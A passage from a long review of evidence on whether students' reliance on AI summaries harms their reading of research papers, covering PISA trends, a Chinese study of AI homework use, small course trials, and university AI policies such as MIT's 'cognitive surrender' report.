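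Schleicher also reports large declines on PISA tasks that require pupils to evaluate information and combine evidence from several places. A student needs these skills for the third question about the amber glasses. Schleicher reports an increase in "hasty reading" too, in which pupils give fast, wrong answers. This resembles the skipping that Liu and colleagues saw after people lost access to AI, but PISA can't show whether chatbots contributed to it.

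University students don't sit a regular test like PISA, and most of the evidence about their reading since 2023 comes from their teachers. For example, Fortune (2026) published an essay by a college teacher who described students' "retreat from reading" and doubted that a single course could reverse it. Teachers notice things that tests don't measure, but they can't easily tell whether this year's students read less than those of 2015 or just have a new way to avoid reading.

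### Phones, the pandemic and shorter reading lists

Schleicher suggests several causes of the long decline, including screen time replacing deeper reading, less reading for enjoyment, and more absence from school since the pandemic. The OECD admits that "We cannot say for sure" whether changing reading habits are to blame.

Phone use could explain the long decline in reading scores better than its recent acceleration. Smartphones were spreading when scores peaked in 2012. But according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, pupils reported spending less leisure time on digital devices outside school in 2025 than in 2022, while reading scores were falling faster than before. They spent more of that time on social networks, so phones could still be responsible for the faster decline if social media does more harm than other screen use.

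The pandemic is particularly hard to separate from chatbots because it came so soon before them. The American pupils who took the 2024 test, between January and March of that year, had been in eighth grade when schools closed in March 2020, according to Chalkbeat's *NAEP scores for class of 2024 show major declines* (2025). They had a badly disrupted start to high school and then about a year with chatbots before the test. Schleicher, in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, says there is no simple relationship between how long a country closed its schools and how its reading scores changed. That makes lost lessons a weaker explanation, but pupils may have picked up habits during the pandemic that had little to do with the length of the closures.

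Schools may also have stopped asking for much reading. Wexler thinks the Kansas students struggled because their schools had never assigned prose like Dickens's, but concedes there is little hard data on how many novels schools assign. Some commentators blame standardised tests for pushing schools towards short passages, but Education Next's *Seven Thoughts about Elite College Students Who Can’t Read Books* replies that American high schools usually have only one standardised English exam in four years. Reading lists can also shrink because students don't read. University teachers told Wexler they had significantly lowered their expectations, which would give later students less practice, whatever started the decline.

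Comparing pupils who use AI with those who don't may not show how much chatbots have affected reading. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), pupils who never or almost never had AI draft their assignments averaged 509 in science in PISA 2025, compared with 481 for those who did so almost every day. The OECD also found lower science scores among pupils who used chatbots to summarise texts. But pupils who used AI about once a week to help them learn did about as well as those who never used it that way.

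These comparisons have the same weakness as Bai's study of Chinese undergraduates, which is that pupils may turn to AI because they already struggle. After 2022, almost any pupil with an internet connection could use a chatbot, and those who chose not to are an unusual group.

### The study of 26,811 Chinese pupils

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, partly avoids this problem by following the same pupils in one county in central China before and after they started using AI. It combines exam and homework records from September 2022 to June 2025 with a survey of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12. The survey asked pupils which month they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 per cent had by June 2025.

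The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change, rather than how well they score. Suppose that pupils who started using AI in January 2024 averaged 100 in the December exam and 81 the following June. Over the same months, pupils who never used AI went from 100 to 101. The estimated effect of AI is the first change minus the second:

(81 − 100) − (101 − 100) = −20

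Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a harder exam or the after-effects of the pandemic. The researchers repeated the calculation for the pupils who started in each month and averaged the results.

This comparison assumes that the two groups' scores would have followed the same path if nobody had used AI. Nobody can check that directly, but before the AI users started using it, their scores had changed in parallel with the other pupils' and differed by only about 0.2 per cent.

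Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. They scored 20 per cent lower in monthly exams, which they took without AI. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18 per cent lower in the college entrance exam. The entrance exam results are less certain because pupils sit each exam only once, so the researchers could not check for earlier trends. If these results are right, the full loss took about two years to appear, and experiments lasting an afternoon or a fortnight could easily miss it.

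About 81 per cent of established AI users finished their homework faster than almost anyone did without AI, got high marks for it and then did badly in exams. Those who still spent as long on homework as pupils without AI did about as well in exams as those pupils. This doesn't prove that the faster users would have done better in exams if they had spent longer on homework, because pupils chose how to use AI.

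### Whether the Chinese study measures reading

The study uses each pupil's overall score in each subject and does not measure reading separately. The table shows how these scores changed in the monthly exams.

| Subject | Change in exam score | Pupils who used AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | −27% | 30–40% |
| Mathematics | −22% | 66% |
| English | −17% | 55% |
| Chinese | −9% | 30–40% |

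Chinese had the smallest loss, and its exams come closest to a reading test because they normally include reading passages. This may be partly because pupils used AI less for Chinese than for mathematics. But they used it no more for social sciences than for Chinese, and the loss in social sciences was three times as large. Perhaps a pupil who lets a chatbot do the geography homework never learns the geography, while someone who has read Chinese for years can still read a new passage. If so, students who rely on AI summaries may lose more subject knowledge than reading ability. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it may not apply to research papers, because undergraduates have had much less practice reading methods sections than these pupils have had reading Chinese.

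The losses were larger among pupils with high earlier marks (24 per cent) than among those with low ones (16 per cent). That counts against the prediction that the weakest students will lose most because they most need the practice.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. A fall of 20 per cent is 1.4 standard deviations. The newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, which strongly opposes AI in schools, compares this with an American loss in reading of about 0.13 standard deviations after the pandemic, though it describes the comparison as rough. The 1.4 figure is inflated because averaging each pupil's marks across seven to nine subjects makes pupils look more alike, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84. These losses are large given that the time pupils saved on homework was only 5 or 6 per cent of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that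 homework is an especially useful kind of study and that pupils probably handed other schoolwork to AI too.

Something else might also have changed when pupils started using AI. For instance, a pupil who gets a first smartphone gains access to chatbots and games in the same month. The researchers reply that only five pupils without AI ever had a fall as large as the average AI user's, so ordinary setbacks are unlikely to explain the result. This answers most such objections well, but the study covers one county, and researchers need to repeat it elsewhere before anyone relies on the 20 per cent figure.

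### A faster decline or a new shortcut

Ross, in *Does Student AI Use Put Deep Reading at Risk?*, asks whether students who have AI summarise their assigned texts are speeding up a decline that began with earlier technology. Ross notes that the critic Sven Birkerts warned in 1994 that electronic media would erode deep reading. On this view, chatbots take away practice from students who were already getting too little. But Ross accepts that early research has not shown lasting damage.

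The opposite view is that chatbots have mostly replaced older shortcuts. On this view, the Kansas students who relied on SparkNotes would not have read *Bleak House* anyway, and someone who used to cite papers from their abstracts loses little by citing them from AI summaries. Wexler gave ChatGPT the novel's first paragraph and found its summary more accurate than most of the students' attempts, though it lacked Dickens's humour.

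This argument works better for novels than for research papers. SparkNotes covers books that thousands of students have to read each year, but nobody writes a study guide to an ordinary journal article. Before chatbots, a student who found the abstract too short or too technical had to open the paper, find another source or give up. A chatbot can summarise any paper and answer questions about it, so it probably also tempts some students who would once have read at least part of the original. In the Chinese county, too, AI seems to have done more than replace older shortcuts, since pupils without it rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes.

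Both views could be right about different students. The effect of chatbots on reading depends on how many students would have read the paper if they had not had a chatbot, and no survey has measured that.

### Data that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts that reading will have declined most among different students.

| Main cause | Where the decline should be largest |
|---|---|
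| Phones | Heavy phone users, including those who rarely use chatbots |
| The pandemic | Year groups that missed the most school, with later ones recovering |
| Shorter reading lists | Students from schools and courses that cut long texts |
| Chatbots | Students who read summaries instead of texts, starting after they took up the habit |

To test these predictions, researchers would need yearly reading scores for the same students, and records of their phone use, their reading lists and what they asked chatbots to do. PISA tests different pupils each time, usually three years apart, so it can't show whether a particular pupil's reading got worse after they started using chatbots.

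Universities could gather better evidence by giving new students a short unaided test on an unfamiliar paper and repeating it each year with a different paper. If some courses restricted AI summaries and similar ones did not, researchers could compare how much each group improved, much as Strömberg and colleagues did with exam scores. Ideally they would choose the restricted courses at random, because teachers who ban summaries may also teach reading differently.

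Students from before 2022 can no longer be tested, but the Kansas researchers recorded how well some of them read seven paragraphs of Dickens in 2015. Giving the same paragraphs to similar students now would show whether they read them any worse, but it would not show what caused any decline.

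## Reports from courses that teach students to read papers with AI

Bradford uses popular articles and expert commentaries to help students read research papers. Other teachers allow chatbots but make students do something with the paper themselves, such as keep a reading log or explain it to the class. The reading in these classes is closer to how students read real papers than the reading in most of the experiments. But the classes are small, few have a comparison group, and some reports measure only students' opinions of the experience.

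### A four-step reading protocol

*A ChatGPT Assisted Reading Protocol for Undergraduate Research Students* sets out a routine that chemists at St. John's University in New York wrote for undergraduates doing research:

1. Students preview the paper. They pick out key words in the title, look for the main findings in the abstract, and skim the headings and figures to predict which questions the paper will answer.
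2. They read it, highlighting important text, revising the highlights as they go and making notes in the margin.
3. They ask ChatGPT about any terms, concepts or methods that are holding them up. First they describe their academic background and give the paper's title and field, so that the answers suit their level.
4. They go back over their notes and the chat, then write their own summary, which can be as short as a sentence or two.

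This is supporting use, and a student who follows the steps has no need for an AI summary.

Eleven students tried the protocol on part of a 2018 paper about coronavirus spike proteins. On average, each student sent ChatGPT 7.1 questions or pieces of background information. The table shows how many students made each kind of request.

| Request | Students (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| Define a term | 11 |
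| Explain a concept | 9 |
| Simplify the paper or an answer | 5 |
| Summarise the text, or respond to the student's own summary | 4 |

The students asked for 31 definitions, about 40 per cent of everything they sent, compared with 2 per cent in Fu and colleagues' logs. Much of the difference is probably due to the protocol, which told students to ask about whatever was holding them up. But these students also had much less text to summarise.

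One student wrote a summary and sent it to ChatGPT, which replied with definitions of terms the student had used. The student then asked further questions about those terms. This takes more thought than asking for a summary, but it was unusual. Five of the 11 students said they never asked a follow-up question.

All 11 students said they would use ChatGPT to read papers again. They liked getting definitions that fitted the paper, though many found it hard to phrase their questions. The researchers analysed the chats and two surveys, but they did not test comprehension or analyse the summaries from the fourth step, which might have shown what students understood. Students' own opinions are a poor substitute for that evidence. In the first survey, eight of 14 students felt confident or very confident about reading papers, although 13 of them read no more than two a month for their research.

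The students in the trial also read only the title, abstract and introduction. They did not read the results or the methods section, which most of the Cambridge undergraduates in Hubbard and Dunbar's survey did not find easy to read.

### Presenting papers at the board

*An Advanced Undergraduate Laboratory Course* (Bai, Fu and Ni, 2025) describes a class of 15 students at Virginia Tech learning calcium imaging, a way of watching nerve cell activity under a microscope. For three weeks, the students split into six groups at the start of each class. Each group had 30 minutes to read a different research article with help from Gemini, Copilot or ChatGPT, and then explained it to the class in a "chalk talk" at the board.

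The instructors encouraged students to paste the abstract into a chatbot and ask for an explanation in high-school English. Students could then look up unfamiliar concepts or ask the chatbot to explain them. With only half an hour, some groups may not have read much beyond the abstract. But the instructors marked them on their answers to questions as well as on how clearly they explained the main ideas and techniques. A group that had read only an AI explanation of the sleep study's abstract could present its main finding, but would struggle if a classmate asked how the researchers had measured sleep.

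Scores for the talks improved significantly by the third week. However, the analysis left out two students who had scored 100 per cent in the first week, treating them as outliers. Their scores could only have stayed the same or fallen, so leaving them out makes the class's improvement look bigger. The students' two weeks of practice at giving this kind of talk could also have raised their scores, even if they read no better.

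In later assignments, students answered open-ended questions about the science in the 18 articles the class had covered. Average accuracy was 84 per cent on the principles of calcium imaging, 100 per cent on the fluorescent protein it uses and 84 per cent on the genetic method for getting that protein into the right cells. These scores are better evidence than opinions, but the instructors had given students summaries of each article's key findings. Students may have learned the answers from those summaries, from the talks or from the articles, and there was no comparison class.

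In a survey about the talks, no student thought they would have done better without AI. In eleven responses, students said AI had sped up their preparation, and in five they said they would have done about as well without it.

### Reading before asking

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania for undergraduates and graduate students in any subject. The first of its four modules teaches them to read single papers. Students read the abstract without AI, examine the tables and figures, and read the introduction and conclusion before asking a chatbot to explain unfamiliar terms and methods. They use those explanations to read the methods and results, then draw their own conclusions before comparing them with an AI summary.

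The final comparison is a sensible use of a summary, but it can mislead students who miss the same details as the AI. The AI summary of the sleep study left out the wrist monitors, an omission that only a student who had noticed them in the paper would see. Other students would find that the two versions matched, and might wrongly conclude that they had understood the paper.

For the module's main assignment, students keep a reading log on three papers. They classify each study's design themselves, give page numbers for the key findings, and list the limitations the authors admit and others the students have spotted. They also record how they used AI. A chatbot could fill in much of this log, so Gogovi also expects students to explain and defend everything they submit, and assesses this mainly through class participation and peer review.

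Twenty-six students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at the start and end of the course. Their average confidence in detecting false AI output rose from 2.88 to 4.08. Their confidence in reading complex papers rose from 3.68 to 4.08, which was not statistically significant (p = .166). Gogovi suggests that this confidence had less room to rise because it was already fairly high. That is plausible, but confidence is a poor measure of reading ability, and a good course on judging evidence might rightly make some students less confident.

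Students had to write the methods section of their final literature review without AI. Gogovi observed that those who had let AI manage the process described what they had done vaguely or inaccurately. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that a short piece of unaided writing can reveal gaps that are hard to see in a polished review.

Students' most consistent complaint was that the weekly assignments took too long. That could make the approach hard to use in ordinary courses, since students often ask for summaries because they lack time.

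### Coaching students to write their own summaries

Students who are given a summary don't have to decide what matters, how the points connect or how to word them, as they would if they wrote it themselves. For example, anyone summarising the sleep study has to decide whether to mention the wrist monitors, but someone who reads only the AI summary doesn't know there was a decision to make. Spirgel and Delaney's results suggest that writing a summary isn't always worth the effort, but feedback on what the writer has missed might make it more useful.

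In *Improving students’ learning performance and summarization ability through a Generative AI-enabled Chatbot*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that college students new to programming used after class to refine their own summaries of concepts in the programming language Python. The researchers report that it significantly improved both the students' coding and their summarising, and that the summaries kept getting better until the end of the study. The abstract doesn't give the number of students or the comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the gains came from the chatbot's coaching or just from the extra time spent on revision. Summarising what a Python list does is also much easier than summarising a paper, because it doesn't involve judging evidence.

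*AI Enhanced Intelligent Texts and Learning Gains* (Crossley, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, iTELL, which makes textbooks interactive. Readers answer short questions as they go and must write a summary at the end of each page. A language model scores how well the summary covers the main points. In an introductory computing course, students could choose between iTELL and a PDF of the same chapters, and received extra credit for choosing iTELL. The researchers matched 72 iTELL users with 72 PDF readers of similar background and programming experience.

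| | Test before the chapters | Test after the chapters |
|---|---|---|
| iTELL | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| PDF | 86.9% | 86.7% |

The iTELL users improved by about 5 points and the other students did not, but the iTELL users started well behind and finished behind. Regression to the mean could explain part of the improvement if some of them chose iTELL for the extra credit after an unusually bad first test. The two tests also covered different topics. Crossley and colleagues conclude that stronger students gained most, but the negative coefficient they report for this comparison seems to imply the opposite.

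They recommend that future experiments separate the effect of writing from the effect of AI feedback. The iTELL website describes a randomised trial of three kinds of digital text, in which the version with AI feedback led to better-written summaries. This doesn't prove that the students could write good summaries without the feedback.

Joshi and Vogel did separate the two, in a small study. AI feedback on people's own margin notes did not measurably improve their comprehension. But people felt far more ownership of notes written with feedback than of AI summaries (median ratings of 97 and 24 out of 100), so feedback doesn't seem to stop people from feeling that the work is theirs.

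### Comments in a shared margin

Some teachers use social annotation, in which students comment on a shared copy of the reading and reply to one another. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lookover*, found that many students do the minimum, although the method should give them a reason to read closely. The researchers analysed 2,873 comments by 55 graduate students on Perusall, an annotation platform. The course required three comments per reading, and students posted almost exactly that number, much as Fu and colleagues' students usually stopped at the required three prompts. The Perusall students posted 72 per cent of their comments in the 24 hours before the deadline, and more than half of their comments received no reply.

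Two coders examined a random sample of 500 comments. They agreed that 55 per cent added something new or built on another student's point, and that 36 per cent mostly reacted to, repeated or directly applied points from the reading or another student. A student could write many of the comments in the second group from an AI summary.

Zhou and colleagues built an AI tool, also called Lookover, that asks students questions about a passage when they start a comment and leaves them to answer. It asks what the passage claims, whether its reasoning is sound and how it connects to the rest of the reading. Only five people have tried it. One who knew the topic well found that the questions suggested new angles. The participant who rated the questions highest was new to the topic and used them throughout, but still wrote only brief reactions. Newcomers may need an explanation before a challenging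 question helps them much. The team has not yet tested comprehension without AI but plans to.

*Building Collaborative Learning* (2024) examines annotation alongside exam results for 112 students on an introductory programming course. Annotation was optional, so this kind of study can't easily separate the effects of annotating from those of being a conscientious student.

### Chatbots built into a course

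In *Exploring generative AI in higher education*, Thüs, Malone and Brünken (2024) tested what students knew before and after, which most course reports do not do. They gave 16 master's students at Saarland University in Germany a tool called OwlMentor to use with their assigned book chapters and research articles. Students could chat with it about a text or have it write multiple-choice questions, which the students checked before adding them to their own quizzes.

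The students answered the same ten questions at the start of the course and a week before the final exam. Those who used OwlMentor improved more on average than those who didn't, but improvement did not correlate significantly with how much students used it. With 16 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had no control group because they wanted everyone on the course to have the same opportunities.

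A course in Cambodia did have control groups. For *Cutting through Complexity*, researchers randomly assigned 92 undergraduates on a ten-week statistics course to read with a GPT-4o chatbot, to read without one while reporting their cognitive load, or to study as usual. Chatbot use was associated with lower extraneous load, the mental effort caused by poor presentation. This fits the argument that chatbots can help students who read in a second language. But all the chatbot users were in one group, so the experiment can't show whether it is better to read before asking the chatbot questions.

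### Shared features and missing comparisons

In the most promising of these courses, students first produce something of their own, such as notes, a judgement about a study's design or a draft summary. They then ask the chatbot about a particular difficulty, and a teacher or classmates check whether they can explain the result. These features make the designs worth trying, but nobody has shown that students who follow them read the next paper better.

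To find out, researchers would first need to compare the same routine with and without a chatbot, because students may benefit from previewing a paper and taking notes whether or not they use AI. The St. John's chemists cite a project from years before ChatGPT in which students used a template called "figure facts" to focus on the data in each figure. The students became better at interpreting data.

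The order in which students read a paper and use a chatbot also needs testing. One group could read the paper before asking a chatbot about it, while another read an AI summary and then the paper, with the same total time for both groups. Another comparison could have some students read an AI summary, others write their own, and a third group write their own and then compare it with the AI's.

*How to Engage Your Readers?* (2024) used a test that would suit all of these comparisons. Participants read a textbook chapter for up to 20 minutes, with or without guiding questions beside it, and then summarised it in at least 100 words without looking back. Teachers could give the same test at the end of a course, using a research paper the students had not seen and adding questions about its evidence.

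These experiments would need to be much larger than the existing ones. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 100 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 SD, roughly the size that Kreijkes and colleagues found for note-taking. The trials at St. John's, Virginia Tech, Lehigh and Saarland had 68 students in total.

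## What universities have changed in rules and assessment

Gogovi could ask 26 students to read a paper before questioning a chatbot about it, but a university with thousands of students has to rely more on general rules and assessments. University rules on AI usually cover the work students hand in, so a student who reads only an AI summary and then writes the essay unaided may not break any of them.

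### Whether misconduct rules cover reading

The University of Oxford's policy on AI in summative assessment (work that counts towards a grade) defines the offence as "submitting work that breaches the specifications defined for a particular assignment". Reading a chatbot's summary instead of the paper would be an offence only if the assignment's instructions ruled it out. The University of Cambridge's *Generative AI and Assessment* also treats AI-generated content as misconduct "when submitted", and gives staff and students more freedom to use AI in independent study.

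The University of Edinburgh's rules come closer to covering reading. *Using generative AI in your studies*, revised on 26 October 2026, lists seven uses of AI that count as misconduct. Most concern the content of assessed work, but one is "Citing and referencing AI-found sources without reading and verifying them". Alya, the Toronto student who had ChatGPT find sources and sometimes never looked at them, would break this rule. A student who cites a paper from the course reading list after reading only an AI summary might not break it, because a lecturer found the paper, even though that student could know as little about the source as Alya does about hers.

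Individual courses can be more explicit. One *Course Policy* forbids students to use AI to "summarize readings in place of completing the assigned reading". This bans using a summary as a substitute for the reading but seems to allow using one as a preview. A student who asks for a summary may intend to read the paper and then run out of time, so whether they have broken the rule depends on what they did after getting the summary.

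### Different rules at different universities

The University of Glasgow encourages students to explore AI for general learning, including "summarising reading materials". It also warns that relying too much on AI can leave gaps in students' knowledge that show up in supervised assessments. The University of Westminster lets students use AI to summarise even for assessed assignments, unless the assignment or module prohibits it.

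By contrast, undergraduates in the University of Chicago's core social science courses have to complete assignments without AI from autumn 2026, and the ban extends to laptops and phones, according to ThePrint's *UChicago bans AI, laptops and phones in core social science courses*. The division's head wrote that the goal was to teach students "to read, write, and think without dependence on AI". This stated goal includes reading, whereas Oxford and Cambridge focus on what students submit.

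Since July 2026, every syllabus at the University of Minnesota has had to include a statement on AI, but "Instructors can choose whether to allow or prohibit the use of AI", according to the university's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*. A statistics teacher and a philosophy teacher can therefore set different rules for good reasons. However, a student on four courses may have to follow four rules, and a general statement about AI may still leave them unsure whether they can have a chatbot summarise a paper.

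More than half of about 3,000 syllabi at Brown University from 2023 to 2025 had no policy on generative AI, according to an audit reported by The Brown Daily Herald (2026). Teachers who do set rules have tended to relax them. Grove (2026), in *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*, describes an analysis of 31,692 syllabi from a public university in Texas between 2021 and 2025. Strict policies eased in every discipline except the arts and humanities, where reading is often a large part of the course.

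Some teachers in those subjects object to summaries in particular. A University of Pennsylvania white paper, quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026), calls using AI to summarise a work "at best, akin to asking a roommate what it is about". The comparison slightly understates what chatbots can do, since most roommates won't have read the work. But students who use a chatbot may be less aware than those who ask a roommate that getting a summary doesn't count as reading the work.

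A rule shared by a group of courses is a compromise between one rule for the whole university and a different one for each teacher. *AI × Learning* (2026), published by Duke Kunshan University in China, notes that teachers of Chicago's core courses agreed on a shared policy for a whole first-year sequence. It suggests that Duke Kunshan's core courses do the same, so that students encounter one consistent rule.

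### Permission to upload the paper

Even where a university allows AI summaries, students may not have permission to upload the paper. University libraries pay for most journals under licences that normally let students read and download articles for their studies, but some of these licences restrict sending articles to an outside company's AI tool. Copyright law may allow some copying for private study, though the exceptions vary between countries. Many open-access papers carry licences that let anyone copy and share them with credit, so students can usually upload these safely. Chatbots generally accept both kinds of file without indicating which kind a student has uploaded.

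Libraries don't always mention licences when they teach students to use AI tools. In the University of Suffolk's *AI tasks*, a library exercise on summarising papers, students try two tools, SciSpace and ChatPDF. The instructions for each include "Upload one of the example papers", with no mention of licences. The library supplies the papers and may have chosen ones that students can share, but a student who later uploaded a subscription article could break its terms.

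In the exercise, students are also asked to spend a minute checking the summaries against the papers, and are advised to search for particular pieces of information. Searching this way is better for finding errors than for finding omissions.

Some universities run their own AI services. Edinburgh promises that outside companies won't train their models on anything students enter into its service, ELM. This protects students' data, but they may still need a publisher's permission to copy an article. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use a summary the publisher provides, such as those in the ACM's library, though students then can't choose what it covers.

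### The MIT report on "cognitive surrender"

The most widely discussed university report on AI in 2026 came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January, MIT's leaders asked a committee to study how people there used AI, identify new ways to teach and assess students, and propose a policy. The 18 members included professors from across the university, four students, the director of libraries and the head of MIT's teaching centre. MIT (2026) released the report on 25 August, and the press covered it widely in September.

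In a short passage about handing thinking over to AI, the committee warns that getting the right answer from a chatbot can create an illusion of learning. It can also trigger "cognitive surrender", the phrase that made headlines, in which students turn to AI "at the first hint of struggle". The committee describes the evidence of harm as "early signals".

The phrase comes from a study by Shaw and Nave at the Wharton business school. According to *The evidence underneath*, they gave nearly 1,400 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and the participants consulted AI more than half the time. The puzzles take a minute or two and have one right answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about students who read summaries of papers.

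The committee's own evidence came from five months of meetings, listening sessions and three surveys, none of which tested what students had learned. The student newspaper, *The Tech*, ran the most relevant survey in autumn 2025. More than half of the 659 undergraduates who responded used language models to summarise papers, as did 52 per cent of the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Ninety per cent of the undergraduates were at least somewhat concerned about relying on the models too much. The committee's own survey had a response rate of only 12 per cent, so people with strong views about AI may be overrepresented.

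The committee reports that students find instructors' guidance on AI unclear, but in the newspaper's survey 75 per cent of undergraduates thought instructors' expectations were clear. In a larger survey of campus life, 72 per cent of undergraduates agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance. The students who came to the listening sessions may have been unusually worried, or students may understand the rules but dislike how much they vary.

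The committee recommends against a single rule for the whole university. It contrasts first-year students, who are still building basic skills, with doctoral candidates who use AI to speed up a literature review in a field they know well. The committee instead wants every course to have a clear policy and explain the reason for it, and offers four models:

- **Unrestricted:** students may use AI for anything.
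- **Limited:** students may use AI for support, such as explanations and editing, but not to produce substantial parts of an assignment.
- **Required:** students must use AI in a specified way.
- **Prohibited:** students may not use AI at all.

The committee expects the limited policy to suit many courses, but it would need extra wording to cover reading. Asking a chatbot what a control group is would clearly count as support. Asking for a summary is harder to classify when the assignment is just to read a paper before a seminar, because it could count as support or as having AI do the assignment.

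The committee also recommends staff to help instructors redesign courses, money for teaching experiments and regular face-to-face work in every course. It wants to teach students how to use AI effectively and when to avoid it. It opposes limits on the number of top grades, because competition for them would make shortcuts more tempting. Harvard, by contrast, will start capping A grades for undergraduates in autumn 2027, according to Higher Ed Dive.

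### How others responded

News reports often made the committee's claims sound stronger. The committee wrote that chatbots "can" trigger cognitive surrender, but the headline of The Straits Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, dropped the "can", as did the AI-generated summary above the article. The headline of *麻省理工学院新发现*, a Chinese article by 科技小蘑菇 (2026), presents a "cognitive decline" among students as a new discovery by MIT. The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* describes "measurable shifts" in campus culture, though the committee gives no figures for its claim that fewer students attend office hours. Journalists, like chatbots, can evidently broaden a claim, and a student who relied on any of these accounts would overstate what MIT had found.

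MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, welcomed the report in *AI and education* (2026). She called this a "watershed" for universities and promised guidance and pilot funding, but thought the most important change would be in campus culture. Elise Cutts, a science journalist and MIT graduate, also admired the report, but observed in *Five takeaways from the MIT report on AI in higher ed* (2026) that the committee had been due to produce a policy and had written something more like a manifesto. That is mostly fair, although the four model policies give instructors a practical starting point.

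Downes (2026), in *AI and Education*, agreed with the recommendations but saw the emphasis on campus life partly as an attempt to keep MIT exclusive now that learning is easier to get elsewhere. "I don't think we need an MIT to do this", Downes wrote. Small seminars and frequent contact with teachers would probably help students read papers at any university, but most have less money than MIT to pay for them.

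### Universities that provide chatbots or require AI skills

Some universities restrict AI, but others want students to use it more. Ohio State University requires every undergraduate from the class of 2029 onwards to graduate "fluent" in applying AI to their own field. Ohio State's *AI Fluency* describes first-year workshops, an optional course on generative AI and a compulsory seminar that covers the basics. The provost argues that graduates should be "bilingual" in their subject and in AI, so that they can help shape its future. Fortune (2025) reported that hands-on experience with AI would become a core expectation from autumn 2025. The university's programme outline mentions hackathons and prototyping workshops but not how to read research with AI.

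California State University (CSU) buys ChatGPT for its staff and students. The renewed contract costs $13 million a year for three years and covers up to 675,000 people, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. That is about $1.60 per person a month. The university's *CSU AI FAQ* gives privacy, continuity and price as reasons for choosing OpenAI, and says the university wants to prepare students for jobs and give students on every campus the same tools.

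The argument about equal access is stronger for advanced work than for summaries. MIT's committee worries that some students can pay $200 a month for models that complete large projects while others can't. But free chatbots can summarise a paper, so a university that buys a better one makes less difference to students who only want the main points.

About 47 per cent of California State's staff and students had activated their accounts by September 2026 (Torres, 2026, *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract*). One master's student, who had mixed feelings about AI, used ChatGPT to summarise texts and video lectures and to write quizzes (Michigan Public, 2026, *This big university system is embracing AI*). Other students and some teachers refuse to use AI because of its environmental impact, mistakes or biases. The university plans to measure the effects on learning, but the achievements it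 has published so far mostly concern how many people have received tools and training.

In the same month that Chicago's core courses banned AI, the university gave every student free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A spokesperson said that access didn't mean every use was permitted, Duke Kunshan University reports. This is reasonable, because a student may need Claude for a computing course and be better off without it in a reading seminar. But students in the core courses have to avoid using a tool the university has just given them.

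### Why a ban on summaries is hard to enforce

Teachers and detection software can examine text that a chatbot wrote, but a student who reads an AI summary of the sleep study and then writes about it unaided hands in no such text. If the essay left out the wrist monitors, the teacher couldn't tell whether the student had read a summary, skimmed the paper, or read it carefully and thought the result unimportant.

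MIT's committee considers it "essentially impossible" to police the use of AI as a study aid outside class, and warns that a complete ban risks both undetected violations and false accusations. It also advises against relying on AI detectors for essays, partly because they may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or neurodivergent students for AI. MIT's disciplinary committee doesn't accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence.

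Records of how students work don't solve the problem either. The committee suggests that instructors ask for an assignment's version history, which would show whether 2,000 words had appeared at once, but not what the student had read beforehand. Chat logs could show that, but Edinburgh promises students that lecturers can't monitor their conversations on ELM. Even if a university did inspect its own system, students could use a different chatbot.

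Mark Payne, who teaches classics and comparative literature at the University of Chicago, complained to the Chicago Maroon that students were using AI to come up with things to say in class discussions, so that people "weren't really talking to each other anymore". But he had not banned chatbots, because a ban would be unenforceable.

An unenforceable rule can still influence students who want to do what the teacher asks, especially if the teacher explains why. But it can also put them at a disadvantage. A student who follows the rule may spend three hours reading a paper and get the same mark as a classmate who spent three minutes on a chatbot summary.

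### Assessments that make reading count

Universities can also give students a reason to read the paper, whatever the rules are. MIT's committee recommends oral exams, portfolios of work from the whole term, and assignments that students complete at home and then discuss in class. After California State gave everyone ChatGPT, many professors there moved to handwritten or multiple-choice tests in class, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*.

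In-class writing prevents a chatbot from writing the answer, but a student could still memorise an AI summary and reproduce it by hand without having read the paper. The questions therefore need to go beyond what a typical summary contains. A teacher who had assigned the sleep study might ask what the wrist monitors showed, or which result gives most reason to doubt the conclusion.

A student could still prepare for an oral exam by asking a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses. The teacher can respond by handing over the results paragraph and asking the student to point to the evidence and explain it. Teachers could also do this in writing, by giving the class an unfamiliar paragraph and asking what follows from it. This tests unaided reading rather than memory, and would be fair to students who had used AI to support their learning.

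Questions about easily missed details work better when the details affect how far to trust the paper's conclusion. If a teacher asks how many students wore the wrist monitors, a good reader may have forgotten the number, and students may learn to hunt for trivia.

A low score also doesn't prove that a student read only a summary. In the experiment by Etkin and colleagues, people scored only a little lower with a summary than with the full passage. Questions about what summaries leave out would probably produce a larger difference, but many students would still score much the same either way. Teachers can use such a quiz to reward students for understanding the paper, but they can't use it to reliably identify those who didn't read it.

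### Costs and accessibility

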